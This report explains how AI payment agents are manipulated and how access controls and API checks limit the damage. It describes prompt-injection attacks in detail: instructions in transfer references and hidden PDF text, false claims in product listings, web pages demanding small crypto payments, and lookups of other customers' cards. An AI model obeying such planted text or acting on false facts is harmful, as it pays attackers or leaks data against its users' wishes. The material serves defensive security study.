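# Access controls and API security against the manipulation of AI payment agents

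## How an AI payment agent works and where it can be manipulated

An AI payment agent is a language model connected to tools that can start, change or approve a payment. Companies use such agents to pay supplier invoices, shoppers use them to place orders, and some cryptocurrency holders use them to move funds between digital wallets. The agent acts by calling application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program sends requests to another. A bank's payment API, for instance, accepts a request that names a payee, an amount and an account to debit, and creates the transfer.

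AI payment agents can be manipulated through the text they read. An invoice, a product page or an email can contain an instruction that the agent's owner never gave. If the model follows it, the agent makes the payment with valid credentials. Access controls are the rules that determine which party may do what to which account, and the software that enforces those rules. API security is the broader work of ensuring that a payment API applies the rules to every request and leaves no way to bypass them. Both fields are decades older than language models, and much of their vocabulary dates from the 1970s and 1980s.

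### A company with three suppliers

Take a small company whose agent handles supplier invoices. The agent can call five tools:

- `list_invoices` returns the invoices awaiting payment, with their full text.
- `get_supplier` returns a supplier's record, including its bank account number.
- `update_supplier` changes that record.
- `create_payment` prepares a transfer to a supplier.
- `approve_payment` releases the transfer to the bank.

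The company has approved three suppliers: a cleaning firm, a stationer and a web host. It caps each payment at €2,000 and total payments per day at €10,000. Its account holds €80,000.

An invoice arrives in the cleaning firm's name for €1,400, a normal amount. It includes a notice that the firm has changed banks and a request to replace the account number on file with a new one. Suppliers do change banks, so the request could be genuine. But if a fraudster wrote it and the account number is changed, the fraudster would receive the €1,400 and every later payment to the cleaning firm until somebody notices.

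How much the company can lose depends on whether software outside the model enforces its payment caps. If it does, five payments of €2,000 use up a day's allowance, and emptying the €80,000 account takes eight days. If the caps are only written in the agent's instructions, one call to `create_payment` could take the full balance. The list of approved suppliers gives less protection than it seems to, because the payee's name is still that of the cleaning firm and only the account number has changed.

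### The path of one payment

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, explains that the model only emits structured requests, and that the application's own code runs them and adds the results to the conversation. Under this arrangement, a payment passes through six stages.

1. **The request.** An employee types that the agent should pay the invoices due this week. The employee supplies the goal, and the company's login system checks who the employee is. Nobody has named a payee or an amount yet.
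2. **The prompt.** The application assembles the text that the model will process: the company's standing instructions, the employee's request, and a description of each tool with the arguments it takes. The developer supplies and reviews most of this, although a description can also come from an outside firm's server.
3. **Reading the invoices.** The model emits a tool call, which is a structured request naming a function and its arguments, here `list_invoices`. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the invoices to the conversation. Whoever sent each invoice supplied its text, and in a simple set-up nobody checks that text before the model processes it.
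4. **Choosing the next call.** In the ordinary course the model calls `get_supplier` and then `create_payment` for €1,400. A misled model calls `update_supplier` first, with the account number from the invoice. The model supplies the arguments at this stage. The application can check them before it executes anything, but a check of format alone will confirm only that the account number looks like an account number.
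5. **The payment API.** The server receives the call along with the agent's credential. It should check that the credential is valid, that its holder may do this to this supplier's record, and that the amount falls under the caps. It normally has no copy of the invoice or the conversation, so a misled agent's request looks exactly like a legitimate one.
6. **The payment network.** After `approve_payment`, the bank receives an instruction to debit the company's account. The bank checks that the instruction comes from its customer and that the balance covers it. It may also compare the payee's name with the account number or run a fraud check. It has no record of what the employee asked for.

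An outsider supplies the account number at the third stage, and most of the later checks examine the employee's login, the agent's credential, the amount or the balance rather than the account number.

Many developers connect the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard whose software kits have passed 400 million downloads a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Whoever builds the server is responsible for the decisive checks. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, requires servers to validate inputs and implement access controls, but only recommends that a human be able to deny a call.

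Attackers can manipulate a payment agent through several routes besides invoice text. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agentic commerce (buying, selling and paying by AI agents), catalogues twelve routes by which a fault in one layer of such a system causes harm in another. The route in the example is called prompt-to-transaction, because injected text triggers a payment. In a tool-to-reasoning attack, a tool returns false data. A tampered `get_supplier` might return the wrong account number, and the model would then pay a thief while following the employee's request. In a tool-to-transaction attack, a compromised tool alters the payee after the model has produced a correct call. Cross-checking the data helps against a false record, but it can't detect this later alteration, which requires a check that the final payment matches the intended one.

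### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request. The agent authenticates to the payment API with a secret key or a token, much as an employee logs in with a password. Authorization decides whether that party may perform a given action on a given object, for example whether the agent may change the cleaning firm's bank details. In the example, authentication works correctly, because the request comes from the company's agent. The weakness is in authorization, because the company gave its agent standing permission to edit supplier records and does not check whose instructions the agent is following when it makes a particular edit.

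A role is a named set of permissions given to a user or agent according to its function. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) gave the example of an airline where a reservation agent could make and cancel bookings, while a boarding agent could also print a flight's passenger list. At the invoice-paying company, a clerk's role might include `list_invoices`, `get_supplier` and `create_payment`, with `approve_payment` reserved for approvers.

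A scope limits what an access token allows its holder to do. If the scope of the agent's token covers only creating payments, the API refuses a call to `update_supplier` whatever the model has read. Just leaving the tool off the agent's list is weaker, because the server may still execute the function for anyone who can get a request to it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) separates tool availability, which is what an agent can invoke, from authorization, which is what it is allowed to do.

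Saltzer and Schroeder also set out the principles that later work on agents repeatedly draws on. One of them, least privilege, means that every program has only the permissions its job requires. An agent asked how much the company owes this month needs `list_invoices` but not permission to pay. An agent asked to pay the cleaning firm needs permission to create one payment to that supplier. Neither needs `update_supplier`, so the example company broke the principle by granting it.

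Limiting an agent to the permissions it needs is difficult. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, compare an agent with a phone app. The app's developer knows its purpose in advance and can declare a fixed list of permissions. An agent takes requests from a user as they come, and each may need different permissions while untrusted text from an earlier task is still in the conversation. Zhou and Zhang add that the permissions depend on the plan as well as the task. An agent can pay the account on file without write access to supplier records, but it needs that access if it plans to update the records from the invoices first. A system that grants whatever the chosen plan needs would then give the agent write access.

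Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. For the company, that includes each `create_payment`, each `approve_payment`, each retry after a timeout and each scheduled transfer. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. In the invoice example, if the company vetted the cleaning firm in January and somebody changed its account number in June, a check of only the firm's name would rely on the January vetting and miss the change.

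The same care applies to the identifiers that tools return. `create_payment` returns a payment number, which the model copies into its call to `approve_payment`. Injected text could lead the model to copy a different number. The MCP specification warns server developers that such a handle "is a name, not a capability": having the number does not prove that the caller is authorized, and the server should check the caller's authorization against it on every call.

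Under separation of privilege, another of the 1975 principles, an action should require two keys held by different parties, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. The example agent holds both `create_payment` and `approve_payment`, so anyone who misleads it can get a payment both created and approved.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text that makes a model pursue an attacker's aims. In a direct injection, the attacker talks to the agent, as when a supplier uses the company's billing chat to persuade it that an unpaid bill has already been approved. In an indirect injection, the text is in data that the agent reads, such as the invoice with the new account number. An indirect attack only requires a way to get a document into the queue, without a login or any contact with the agent.

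*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack. An invoice can contain an instruction that the model ignores. For payments, it is also useful to distinguish a misled model from a completed transfer. Even if the model follows the instruction, access controls can prevent the transfer by making the API refuse the call.

Security engineers called the underlying problem the "confused deputy" long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare's engineers had installed a compiler in a system directory and given it permission to write files there so that it could keep usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the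 same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

The compiler had the right to access that file, but the user did not. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and had no way to specify which one applied to a given file. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. In the example, the payment agent is the deputy. It has the right to edit the company's records and the sender of the invoice does not, but the API receives only the agent's credential.

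Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies an object and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of just a file name. A user without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it, so the trick would fail. Tymshare had first tried having the compiler specify which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two.

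How far the remedy applies to language models is disputed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers can stop SQL injection completely with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database treats the typed text as data. He sees no equivalent inside a language model, so he argues for reducing the damage rather than waiting for a complete fix. Capabilities can still be used in the software around the model, where ordinary code can control which references the agent holds.

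### Why the model cannot decide who has permission

A model may break a rule in its instructions against changing bank details at a supplier's request, because the company's rule and the supplier's request reach it through the same channel. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* describes how software combines trusted instructions and outside data into one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), all of which the same layers of the model process.

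Labels in the sequence mark which text came from the user and which came from a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much these labels affect the model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained simple classifiers to identify each passage's label from that activity. Because the words were the same under every label, the classifiers could learn only the label's effect.

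The researchers also applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening that included the model's own written reasoning. With correct labels, the reasoning scored 85 percent as "own reasoning". When they relabelled the entire conversation as user text, the reasoning still scored 85 percent as "own reasoning" and only 2 percent as "user", so the wording mattered more than the label. Similarly, text written like a user's request but labelled as tool output scored between 79 and 88 percent as "user" in three models. An invoice line worded like an employee's request can therefore register as coming from an employee. The gardening test used gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, and stronger models may distinguish sources better.

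There is evidence that the newest models are much harder to mislead. The Decoder reported that attackers got past Claude Opus 5 in 2.0 percent of cases within 15 attempts on a general injection test, and never in 129 browser scenarios. Even a small failure rate is a problem for a payment system. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a gatekeeper that correctly refuses 99 percent of unauthorized requests still leaves 1 percent for an attacker to exploit. If one manipulated invoice in a hundred gets through, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends a hundred has about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Real attackers also learn from their failures, which raises their chances further.

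Companies long ago stopped relying on a clerk's judgement alone because clerks fall for fake invoices. They require a second signature or a phone call to a known number before they change bank details. The same reasoning applies to an AI model, which also makes errors, even if it falls for fake invoices less often than a clerk.

The company also cannot simply order the model to ignore every request in a document, because an invoice is itself a request for money, with a due date and a payment reference that the agent has to use. Christodorescu and colleagues treat adjusting to such input as a wanted feature of agents. They distinguish it from an attack by where the input came from and how large a change it causes.

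Even a model that never fell for a trick couldn't tell from an invoice alone whether the cleaning firm really has a new bank, or whether the company's rules let the firm change its account number by invoice. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between evidence and authority. A trusted directory can help an agent identify a recipient it already has permission to use, but adding a recipient named in a document requires new authority, which the document cannot provide. The invoice can give the agent a reason to look into a change, but someone entitled to approve the change must do so, and ordinary code must check that they did.

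David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who controls the text can directly use any tool the model can call, and to ask what the worst outcome would be. He also cites a rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes a party's information, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A cleaning firm can submit an invoice to the company but cannot edit its records, so an agent reading that invoice should not be able to edit them either. Taken literally, the rule would also stop the agent from paying the invoice it had just read, so another component, with its own checks, has to release the money.

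### What sets payments apart

A payment made by a misled agent is harder to undo than a bad summary, and how much harder depends on the payment network. Once a blockchain has confirmed a transfer, no operator can ordinarily reverse it. With a card payment, the cardholder can dispute the charge and the card issuer can take the money back from the merchant, which is called a chargeback. Bank transfers are easier to reverse than blockchain transfers but harder than card payments. The sending bank can ask for the money back, but an instant euro transfer arrives within about ten seconds, and a thief can move the money on before anyone at the company opens the invoice.

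The agent's speed makes this worse. Mao and colleagues define an autonomous financial agent partly by the fact that no human approves each transaction, and they rank autonomy from level 0, where the agent only advises, to level 3, where people just set goals and constraints. The invoice agent is at about level 2 because it acts alone within a policy and people review its work periodically. If they review it on Fridays, a fraud that begins on Monday can reach the daily cap several times before anyone checks.

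The survey sorts the threats to such agents into five dimensions, and they bear on the invoice agent very unevenly.

Agent integrity concerns whether something has corrupted the agent's decisions. The manipulated invoice and poisoned memory are both integrity problems. If the agent stores the new account number in its long-term notes, the fraud can continue after the conversation in which it began.

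Transaction authorization concerns whether the agent's payments stay within verifiable limits. It includes caps, scopes and approvals, as well as newer schemes such as the Agent Payments Protocol, which records what a user intends before any money moves. Most of the protection that access control can give the company comes from transaction authorization.

Inter-agent trust matters once the cleaning firm has its own agent to send invoices and negotiate terms. The company's agent then has to establish whom the other agent represents. A signature or wallet address proves that its holder controls a key, but it doesn't show what the holder is authorized to agree to.

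Market manipulation matters for agents that trade, but has little to do with agents that make routine payments, such as paying a firm's cleaners. Many trading agents run on similar models, so false news could make them all react at once. Spending limits on individual agents do not prevent this, because each trade can be within its agent's limits while the trades together move the price.

Regulatory compliance covers money-laundering rules, audit records and liability. One concern in the survey is structuring, the practice of splitting a sum into smaller payments that each stay under a reporting threshold. Structuring can also get around the company's own cap of €2,000 per payment. A single payment of €6,000 exceeds the cap, but three payments of €2,000 do not, so only the limit on the daily total stops them.

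The survey focuses on blockchain and API-based commerce and largely excludes traditional payment rails, so its emphasis on irreversible loss fits a crypto wallet better than a company bank account. It labels some of its twelve routes speculative, but lists prompt-to-transaction among the most immediate risks because that route turns text anyone can send into a payment the agent is authorized to make.

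## How attacker-written text reaches an agent that can pay

Attackers can put text in front of a payment agent through an invoice, the reference on a bank transfer, a product listing, a web page, a tool description or a message from another agent. Most of the evidence about these routes comes from researchers who attacked test systems or their own accounts, and documented losses are much rarer.

### Transfer references

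Anyone who knows an account number can add a line to that account's transaction history by sending it a cent or two. When the account holder asks a banking assistant about recent payments, the app fetches the records, including the senders' payment references, and passes them to the model.

Vissers and Van hamme (2026), of the security company Blue41, describe a test of this route in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*. They sent €0.02 to an account at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, and put an instruction in the payment's description field. When the account holder asked Bunq's assistant for recent transactions, it answered with a phishing message that posed as a request from the bank to log in again. Customers have good reason to trust such a message, because it appears in the bank's own app and can mention real payments.

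Bunq's existing filters against prompt injection missed this description because it looked like ordinary transaction data when checked in isolation. Blue41 discussed remedies with the bank, including withholding transaction fields that the assistant does not need and restricting the links it can show. Blue41 and Bunq then confirmed that the bank's fix worked. The attack was a controlled demonstration, and Vissers and Van hamme report no real victims.

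In *Banking AI XSS* (2026), Positive Security tested its own bank's AI assistant, which could answer questions and add payees to a business account. The firm found that the bank's website displayed the assistant's replies without neutralizing HTML code in them. If an attacker got the assistant to repeat a piece of code, the customer's browser would run it. This is cross-site scripting (XSS), a web flaw much older than AI assistants. The code could then send requests to the bank's API as the logged-in customer, and the firm considered multi-factor authentication the only remaining barrier to emptying the account. Its demonstration only retrieved the user's email address.

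The researchers delivered the code through two transfers of one cent each. References in SEPA, the euro payment system, hold at most 140 characters and exclude the angle brackets that HTML needs. This would normally block such an attack, but the model turned permitted substitutes back into code. In the recorded demonstration, the researchers repeated some of the instructions in the customer's own prompt because they were wary of sending too many test payments through a live bank, so they did not show that the transfers alone were enough. They reported the display flaw on 13 July 2026, and the bank fixed it two days later. The researchers mention no customer losses.

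### Invoices and uploaded files

Sending a company an invoice costs nothing and requires only an email address. The agent extracts all the text in the invoice file, including text a person viewing the page would not see.

In a second demonstration, Positive Security hid white text on a white background in a PDF invoice. The customer uploaded the file and made an ordinary request, asking the assistant to add the payee named in it, and the attacker's code ran. Orders openly addressed to the AI agent tended to trigger the bank's safeguards, but a polite request to verify an unusual payee name did not.

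A scanner can look for hidden text by comparing what a file contains with what the page displays. But the notice of new bank details in the cleaning firm's invoice is visible, and honest suppliers write similar notices, so a scanner would find nothing unusual.

### Product descriptions

A shopping agent uses product descriptions to decide which item fits the user's request. Merchants write these descriptions themselves, so an attacker needs only a shop on a marketplace that the agent searches to get text to the agent. Two groups tested what a dishonest merchant could do with product descriptions under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses signed records of the user's request, the cart and the payment.

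Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built an AP2 shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten trials with honest product descriptions, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first. The researchers then added an instruction to one product's description telling the agent to favour that product, and the agent ranked it first in all ten trials. The ranking clearly contradicted the user's request in six of those trials. The product partly matched the request in the other four, so the instruction's effect there is harder to isolate. The results show that the attack can work, but ten trials of one task on one model give little idea of how often it would succeed.

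Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran larger tests on AP2's sample agent, with its code unchanged. In one attack, they put instructions in a product description to corrupt the cart, for instance by adding an item or raising a price. An attempt counted as successful if the signed cart contained a line the user had never seen, a changed price or a total that did not match its lines. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the sample's default model, 28 of 50 attempts (56 percent) succeeded. This was the researchers' third wording of the attacks. The first had succeeded 14 percent of the time and the second 34 percent, on the same model and with the same scoring. An attacker who can test wordings on a copy of the agent could also choose the most successful one.

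Another of their attacks put one false claim about stock or product lineage in the description, with no instruction to the agent. For example, the claim could be that the cheaper item was discontinued and a more expensive one was its successor. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which replaces the default model, the agent recommended the more expensive item in 73.3 percent of 90 scenarios. The resulting cart contained a real product at its listed price, so every signature and price check passed.

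Across seventeen Google models, the false claim succeeded between 23.3 and 73.3 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell for it in 41.1 percent of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in only 1.2 percent. Claude declined to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand, proposed a third product, or checked availability with the merchant. (That last step is of limited use when the merchant is the one lying.)

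### Why a false fact is harder to refuse than a command

AI developers train models to distrust instructions that turn up in data. A command in a product description stands out because a description is not supposed to direct the agent's actions. But a false statement about stock looks like the statements merchants make constantly, most of which are true, and an agent that ignored them all could not shop. To reject the false one, the model would need evidence from the merchant's warehouse, which the conversation does not contain.

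The agent also reasons soundly from the false claim. The user wants a product that is available, and the cheaper one apparently isn't, so the agent picks the successor. Even a perfect separation of instructions from data, such as parameterised queries give databases, would not prevent this, because the false sentence is data and the agent treats it as data.

Louck and colleagues tried to measure how differently models respond to commands and to false facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a command to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios, but acted on a false fact in 9 of 32. Across 27 models from six organizations, false facts succeeded 71.8 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because the commands and the facts were tested in different sets of scenarios. Some models were also much more likely than others to follow commands. xAI's Grok models did so in more than half of cases, compared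 with about 4 percent for recent versions of Claude Opus.

Some of the false facts concerned the transaction. A listing might state that the final price was higher, that an accessory could not be sold separately, or that the payment should go to a different payee. Nearly every model filled the cart according to these claims, and only Claude Opus 5 pointed them out to the user. The cleaning firm's notice is the same kind of attack, because "we have changed banks" is a factual claim. Training a model to ignore commands in invoices would not necessarily stop it from treating the notice as true.

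### Web pages

An attacker can publish a web page for the price of a domain name, and may be able to comment on someone else's page for free. Agents read web pages when they look up a product, a price or the fix for an error. The text they receive can differ from what a visitor sees, because a page's author can place text off screen, make it too small to see or put it in the metadata.

How a false claim reaches an agent matters as much as its wording. When Louck and colleagues pasted their most effective false claim into Google's consumer assistant, the assistant recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials. When it fetched the same sentence from a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all twelve. It never did so when the page lacked the claim. The assistant apparently filtered text that users typed but not text that it retrieved, which is how merchants' text reaches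 it.

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for real prompt injection attacks in Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each. Its researchers searched for typical injection phrases, used Gemini to classify the pages, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial hits were articles about prompt injection. The genuine injections were largely pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, and notices meant to keep AI agents away. The attempts to steal data or delete files were few and crude. The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no page counts, and the archive leaves out most social media. None of the examples Google published contained a request for payment.

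Other researchers did find pages with instructions to spend or send money. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, lists live pages with instructions to buy a subscription, make a donation, order running shoes or send $5,000 through PayPal. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* reports ten cases found by the security company Forcepoint, two of them financial. One is the same $5,000 page, and the running-shoe site also appears in a list from the security company Zscaler, so adding up the reports would count some attackers twice. Unit 42 has separately described a coupon site that adds a hidden gift card to an agent's cart, but its staff devised that scenario with the help of language models.

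Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* gives the fullest account of a web page designed to make agents pay. The site posed as documentation for a Python library and used search-engine tricks to rank highly. A programmer's agent that landed there while fixing an error would find hidden text presenting a $3 licence fee as the solution. It could pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. After a crypto payment, the page produced a fake licence key, so the agent would seem to have solved the problem. Zscaler tested 26 models in a sandbox, using an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit. Four paid: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

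SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that Amit Banker, Zscaler's research director, suspects attackers ask for only $1 to $5 to stay below fraud alerts and agents' spending limits. The example company's €2,000 cap would not stop a $3 payment, but its list of approved suppliers would if software enforced the list.

It is unclear whether any agent outside a laboratory has paid these sites. The attacker's crypto wallet had received money, but in larger sums than the page requested, and Zscaler suspects the money came from earlier attacks. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public incident database, attributes financial losses to the campaign in a summary labelled as AI-generated. Zscaler's own report documents no losses, and neither Unit 42 nor Sewani identifies a victim.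 These pages are evidence only of attempted theft, though thefts through agents have happened in other cases, such as that of the crypto agent Bankr.

Zscaler also tested a site that impersonated DeBank, a tool for tracking crypto holdings. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when the researchers supplied the genuine site for comparison. Without the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone.

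### Tool descriptions and messages from other agents

A tool's publisher writes its description, which the model uses to decide when to call the tool and how to fill in its arguments. An attacker who publishes a currency converter could, for example, falsely state in its description that foreign transfers have to pass through a particular account. Building a tool that somebody will install takes more effort than sending an invoice, but the tool's description reaches the model before any invoice does.

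A company may review a tool when it installs it and never check it again. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) cites postmark-mcp, a software package that had 15 clean releases before a later one added code to steal email. That attack changed the package's code, but a tool's description can also change after approval.

Anyone who can register an agent in a marketplace can send messages to other agents there. For example, a buyer's agent asks a seller's agent whether an item is in stock and uses the answer. Louck and colleagues repeated their false-fact attack on two systems unrelated to AP2. On uAgents, a framework in which autonomous agents exchange messages, the false claim led the buyer to choose the more expensive product in 30 of 30 trials. On CoralOS, where a coordinator chooses among marketplace agents, the attack succeeded in 29 of 30. Without the claim, neither system chose the more expensive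 product in any of 30 trials.

Standardized messaging does not stop attacker-written text from reaching a payment agent. AP2 uses a standard called Agent2Agent for communication between agents, and Debi and colleagues point out that this standard governs the structure of messages but not their content. A seller's agent can therefore send false information in a correctly formatted message.

### AgentDojo and the scores of newer models

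Much of the research on resistance to attacker-written text uses AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes the benchmark's four sets of tasks, which cover banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. Each test pairs a legitimate request with an attacker's goal. In the banking set, the agent has tools to send money, schedule a transfer or change a scheduled one, and the attack text can be in a transaction record that the agent reads during the task. Software then checks the agent's tool calls and the state of the simulated account to see whether the attacker's goal was met. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve that goal.

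Newer models resist the original attacks very well. Kodathala ran 20 banking pairs on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and no attack succeeded on either model, even without added defences. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), plain commands planted in AgentDojo data worked in at most 0.1 percent of cases on every model except Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, where they worked in 13.4 percent.

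A model that scores zero can still be vulnerable. Fable 5 completed none of the users' own tasks while under attack, though it completed all of them otherwise, so an attacker who only wanted to delay the company's payments would have succeeded. Twenty trials is also a small sample, because a model that fails one time in ten would get through 20 independent trials without a failure about 12 percent of the time.

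Measured attack success also depends on the scoring rule. *Render Before Reading* (2026) explains that under AgentDojo's strict rule, an attack succeeds only if the agent completes the attacker's goal with the required arguments, so a payment attempt with a wrong detail counts as a failed attack. Kodathala put a separate program in front of the tools to block unauthorized calls, and it caught seven attacker-directed calls from the two models, including payments and two password changes.

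An agent's caution can also be mistaken for resistance to attack. In *Render Before Reading*, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero with its default instructions, but it had often just postponed financial actions whose details were unclear. For the main tests, the researchers told it that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification. A company that wants its invoices paid without interruptions might well give its agent the same instruction.

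The original attacks are also old and public. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new ones. The fixed attack succeeded less than 10 percent of the time on DeepSeek-v4-Pro. A filter called PIGuard reduced that to zero, but it also cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 89.5 to 54.4 percent. The generated attacks still succeeded 13.2 percent of the time on banking. Attacks were more successful when the user left the action open, as an employee would by asking an agent to pay whatever is due this week. On Gemini 2.5 Flash without defences, banking attacks succeeded in 66.7 percent of such cases, compared with 13.9 percent when the request was fully specified.

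### The case for training, and what a payer cannot verify

Training models to resist manipulation is worth the effort because it makes them harder to fool at every entry point and requires no changes to the payment API. A resistant model can also catch a false claim when nothing in the cart is wrong. Model training was the strongest protection in Louck and colleagues' experiments, and Claude Opus 5's rate of 1.2 percent shows how resistant a commercially available model can be.

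Determined attackers still get through sometimes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from late 2025. Contestants also had to keep any sign of the attack out of the agent's final reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the conversation and knew which tool call to aim for, advantages that real attackers often lack, and newer models may do better. But contestants kept succeeding at a roughly steady rate throughout, so they were not running out of ideas.

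A company choosing a model cannot reliably judge its resistance to manipulation from its price, vendor or capability. Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks modelled on incidents with real agents, and the most expensive model refused only half of the attacks. Models from the same vendor can also differ widely. When merchant text told agents to look up another customer's payment credentials, one of Google's open-weight models complied in 5 percent of Louck and colleagues' trials, while Google's Flash-Lite line complied in 95 percent. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between capability and resistance.

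The company could run its own tests, but the results apply only to the model version it tested. Under the false-stock attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed in 23.3 percent of cases and its successor in 73.3 percent. A company that tested the older model and then accepted the upgrade would have roughly tripled its failure rate under that attack.

Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Louck and colleagues at first recorded a failure rate of zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro because a length limit had cut off its answers before they named a product. With a higher limit, the rate was 61.9 percent. In one trial on the premium version of Google's consumer assistant, the model correctly identified the page's text as an attempt at prompt injection, but it followed the false claim in 11 of the other 12 trials on the same page.

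## API flaws that turn a misled agent into a lost payment

A company cannot be sure how its model will respond to a manipulated invoice, but it can control how its payment API handles the resulting request. A misled agent loses money only when a server accepts a request it should have refused. Most of the flaws that allow this are common ones that affected websites and phone apps long before AI payment agents existed.

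OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, lists the most important API flaws in its API Security Top 10, last updated in 2023. Its newer lists cover other subjects. *Issue 284* of an API security newsletter points out that the 2025 Top 10 is the general one, and the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) has issued a Top 10 for applications built on language models, along with a standard for controlling agents. The API list's age matters little here, because a server receives the same request whether a person, a script or a model wrote it.

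Three of the ten classes are authorization failures. They differ in whether the server fails to check the caller's permission to use a particular record, a field of that record, or an operation. Shkedy, one of the project's leaders, lists "Authorization, Authorization, Authorization" as the first trend behind the edition in *OWASP API Security Top 10 List 2023 Refresh*.

### Looking up another person's card

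Broken object-level authorization is an API flaw that lets a caller access another person's record by giving its identifier. In the example in *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization*, a caller changes `shop1` to `shop2` in a request's URL and receives another shop's financial information. The server checked that the caller was logged in, but not that the caller was allowed to see the second shop's information.

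The sample shopping agent for AP2 can make such a call. Before it can pay, the agent has to find out which cards the user has, so it calls `get_payment_methods` on the user's digital wallet service, which AP2 calls the credentials provider. The model fills in the call's argument, an email address. Anyone who can influence the model can therefore try to make it fill in somebody else's address.

Debi and colleagues posed as a dishonest user and typed prompts to their own AP2 agent. In 2 of 10 trials, the agent disclosed data from another person's account, and in 3 more it made a partial attempt. In one of the failures, it accepted the user's claim to a different identity and fetched the data without checking again.

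Louck and colleagues moved the instruction into a merchant's product description, and the shopper was honest. AP2's sample agent, running on its default model, looked up a second person's payment methods in 45 of 50 scenarios, or 90 percent. Two earlier wordings of the instruction had succeeded 32 and 60 percent of the time. The attacker, the wording and the model all differed between the two studies, so the gap between 20 and 90 percent is weak evidence that AP2 became less safe.

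Both groups used invented customers, and neither charged a card. In Louck and colleagues' tests, the agent received a label such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", without the full card number. AP2's payment record uses that label to identify the card to charge, so a stranger's label in the conversation is a step towards charging the wrong person. Louck and colleagues did not test whether a wallet would sign such a payment. AP2's signatures cannot prevent the lookup itself, because it happens before there is a cart to sign.

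The simplest fix is for the wallet service to refuse any request whose account differs from the one behind the login session. Louck and colleagues agree that this check stops the leak if it is written correctly. A more robust fix is to remove the email argument and have the server identify the user from the session. The call then has no field in which a manipulated model could name another customer.

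In the proposed design, the agent sends a session identifier and gets back a single-use token that works only for one cart and one merchant, which also stops a dishonest merchant from reusing it elsewhere. Its designers checked it with software that explores every state of a small model with three users and two sessions. The proof assumes that the agent never sees another session's identifier. If those identifiers were easy to guess or appeared in the conversation, an attacker could swap them as easily as email addresses. A server avoids this problem by taking identity from the authenticated connection and ignoring any identity the model supplies.

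Google accepted the report as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer, but the lookup still worked on the current sample code when Louck and colleagues wrote their paper. Both the wallet service and the merchant's payment processor must make changes to support the token design. Customers of merchants that have not switched remain exposed as long as the old call stays available.

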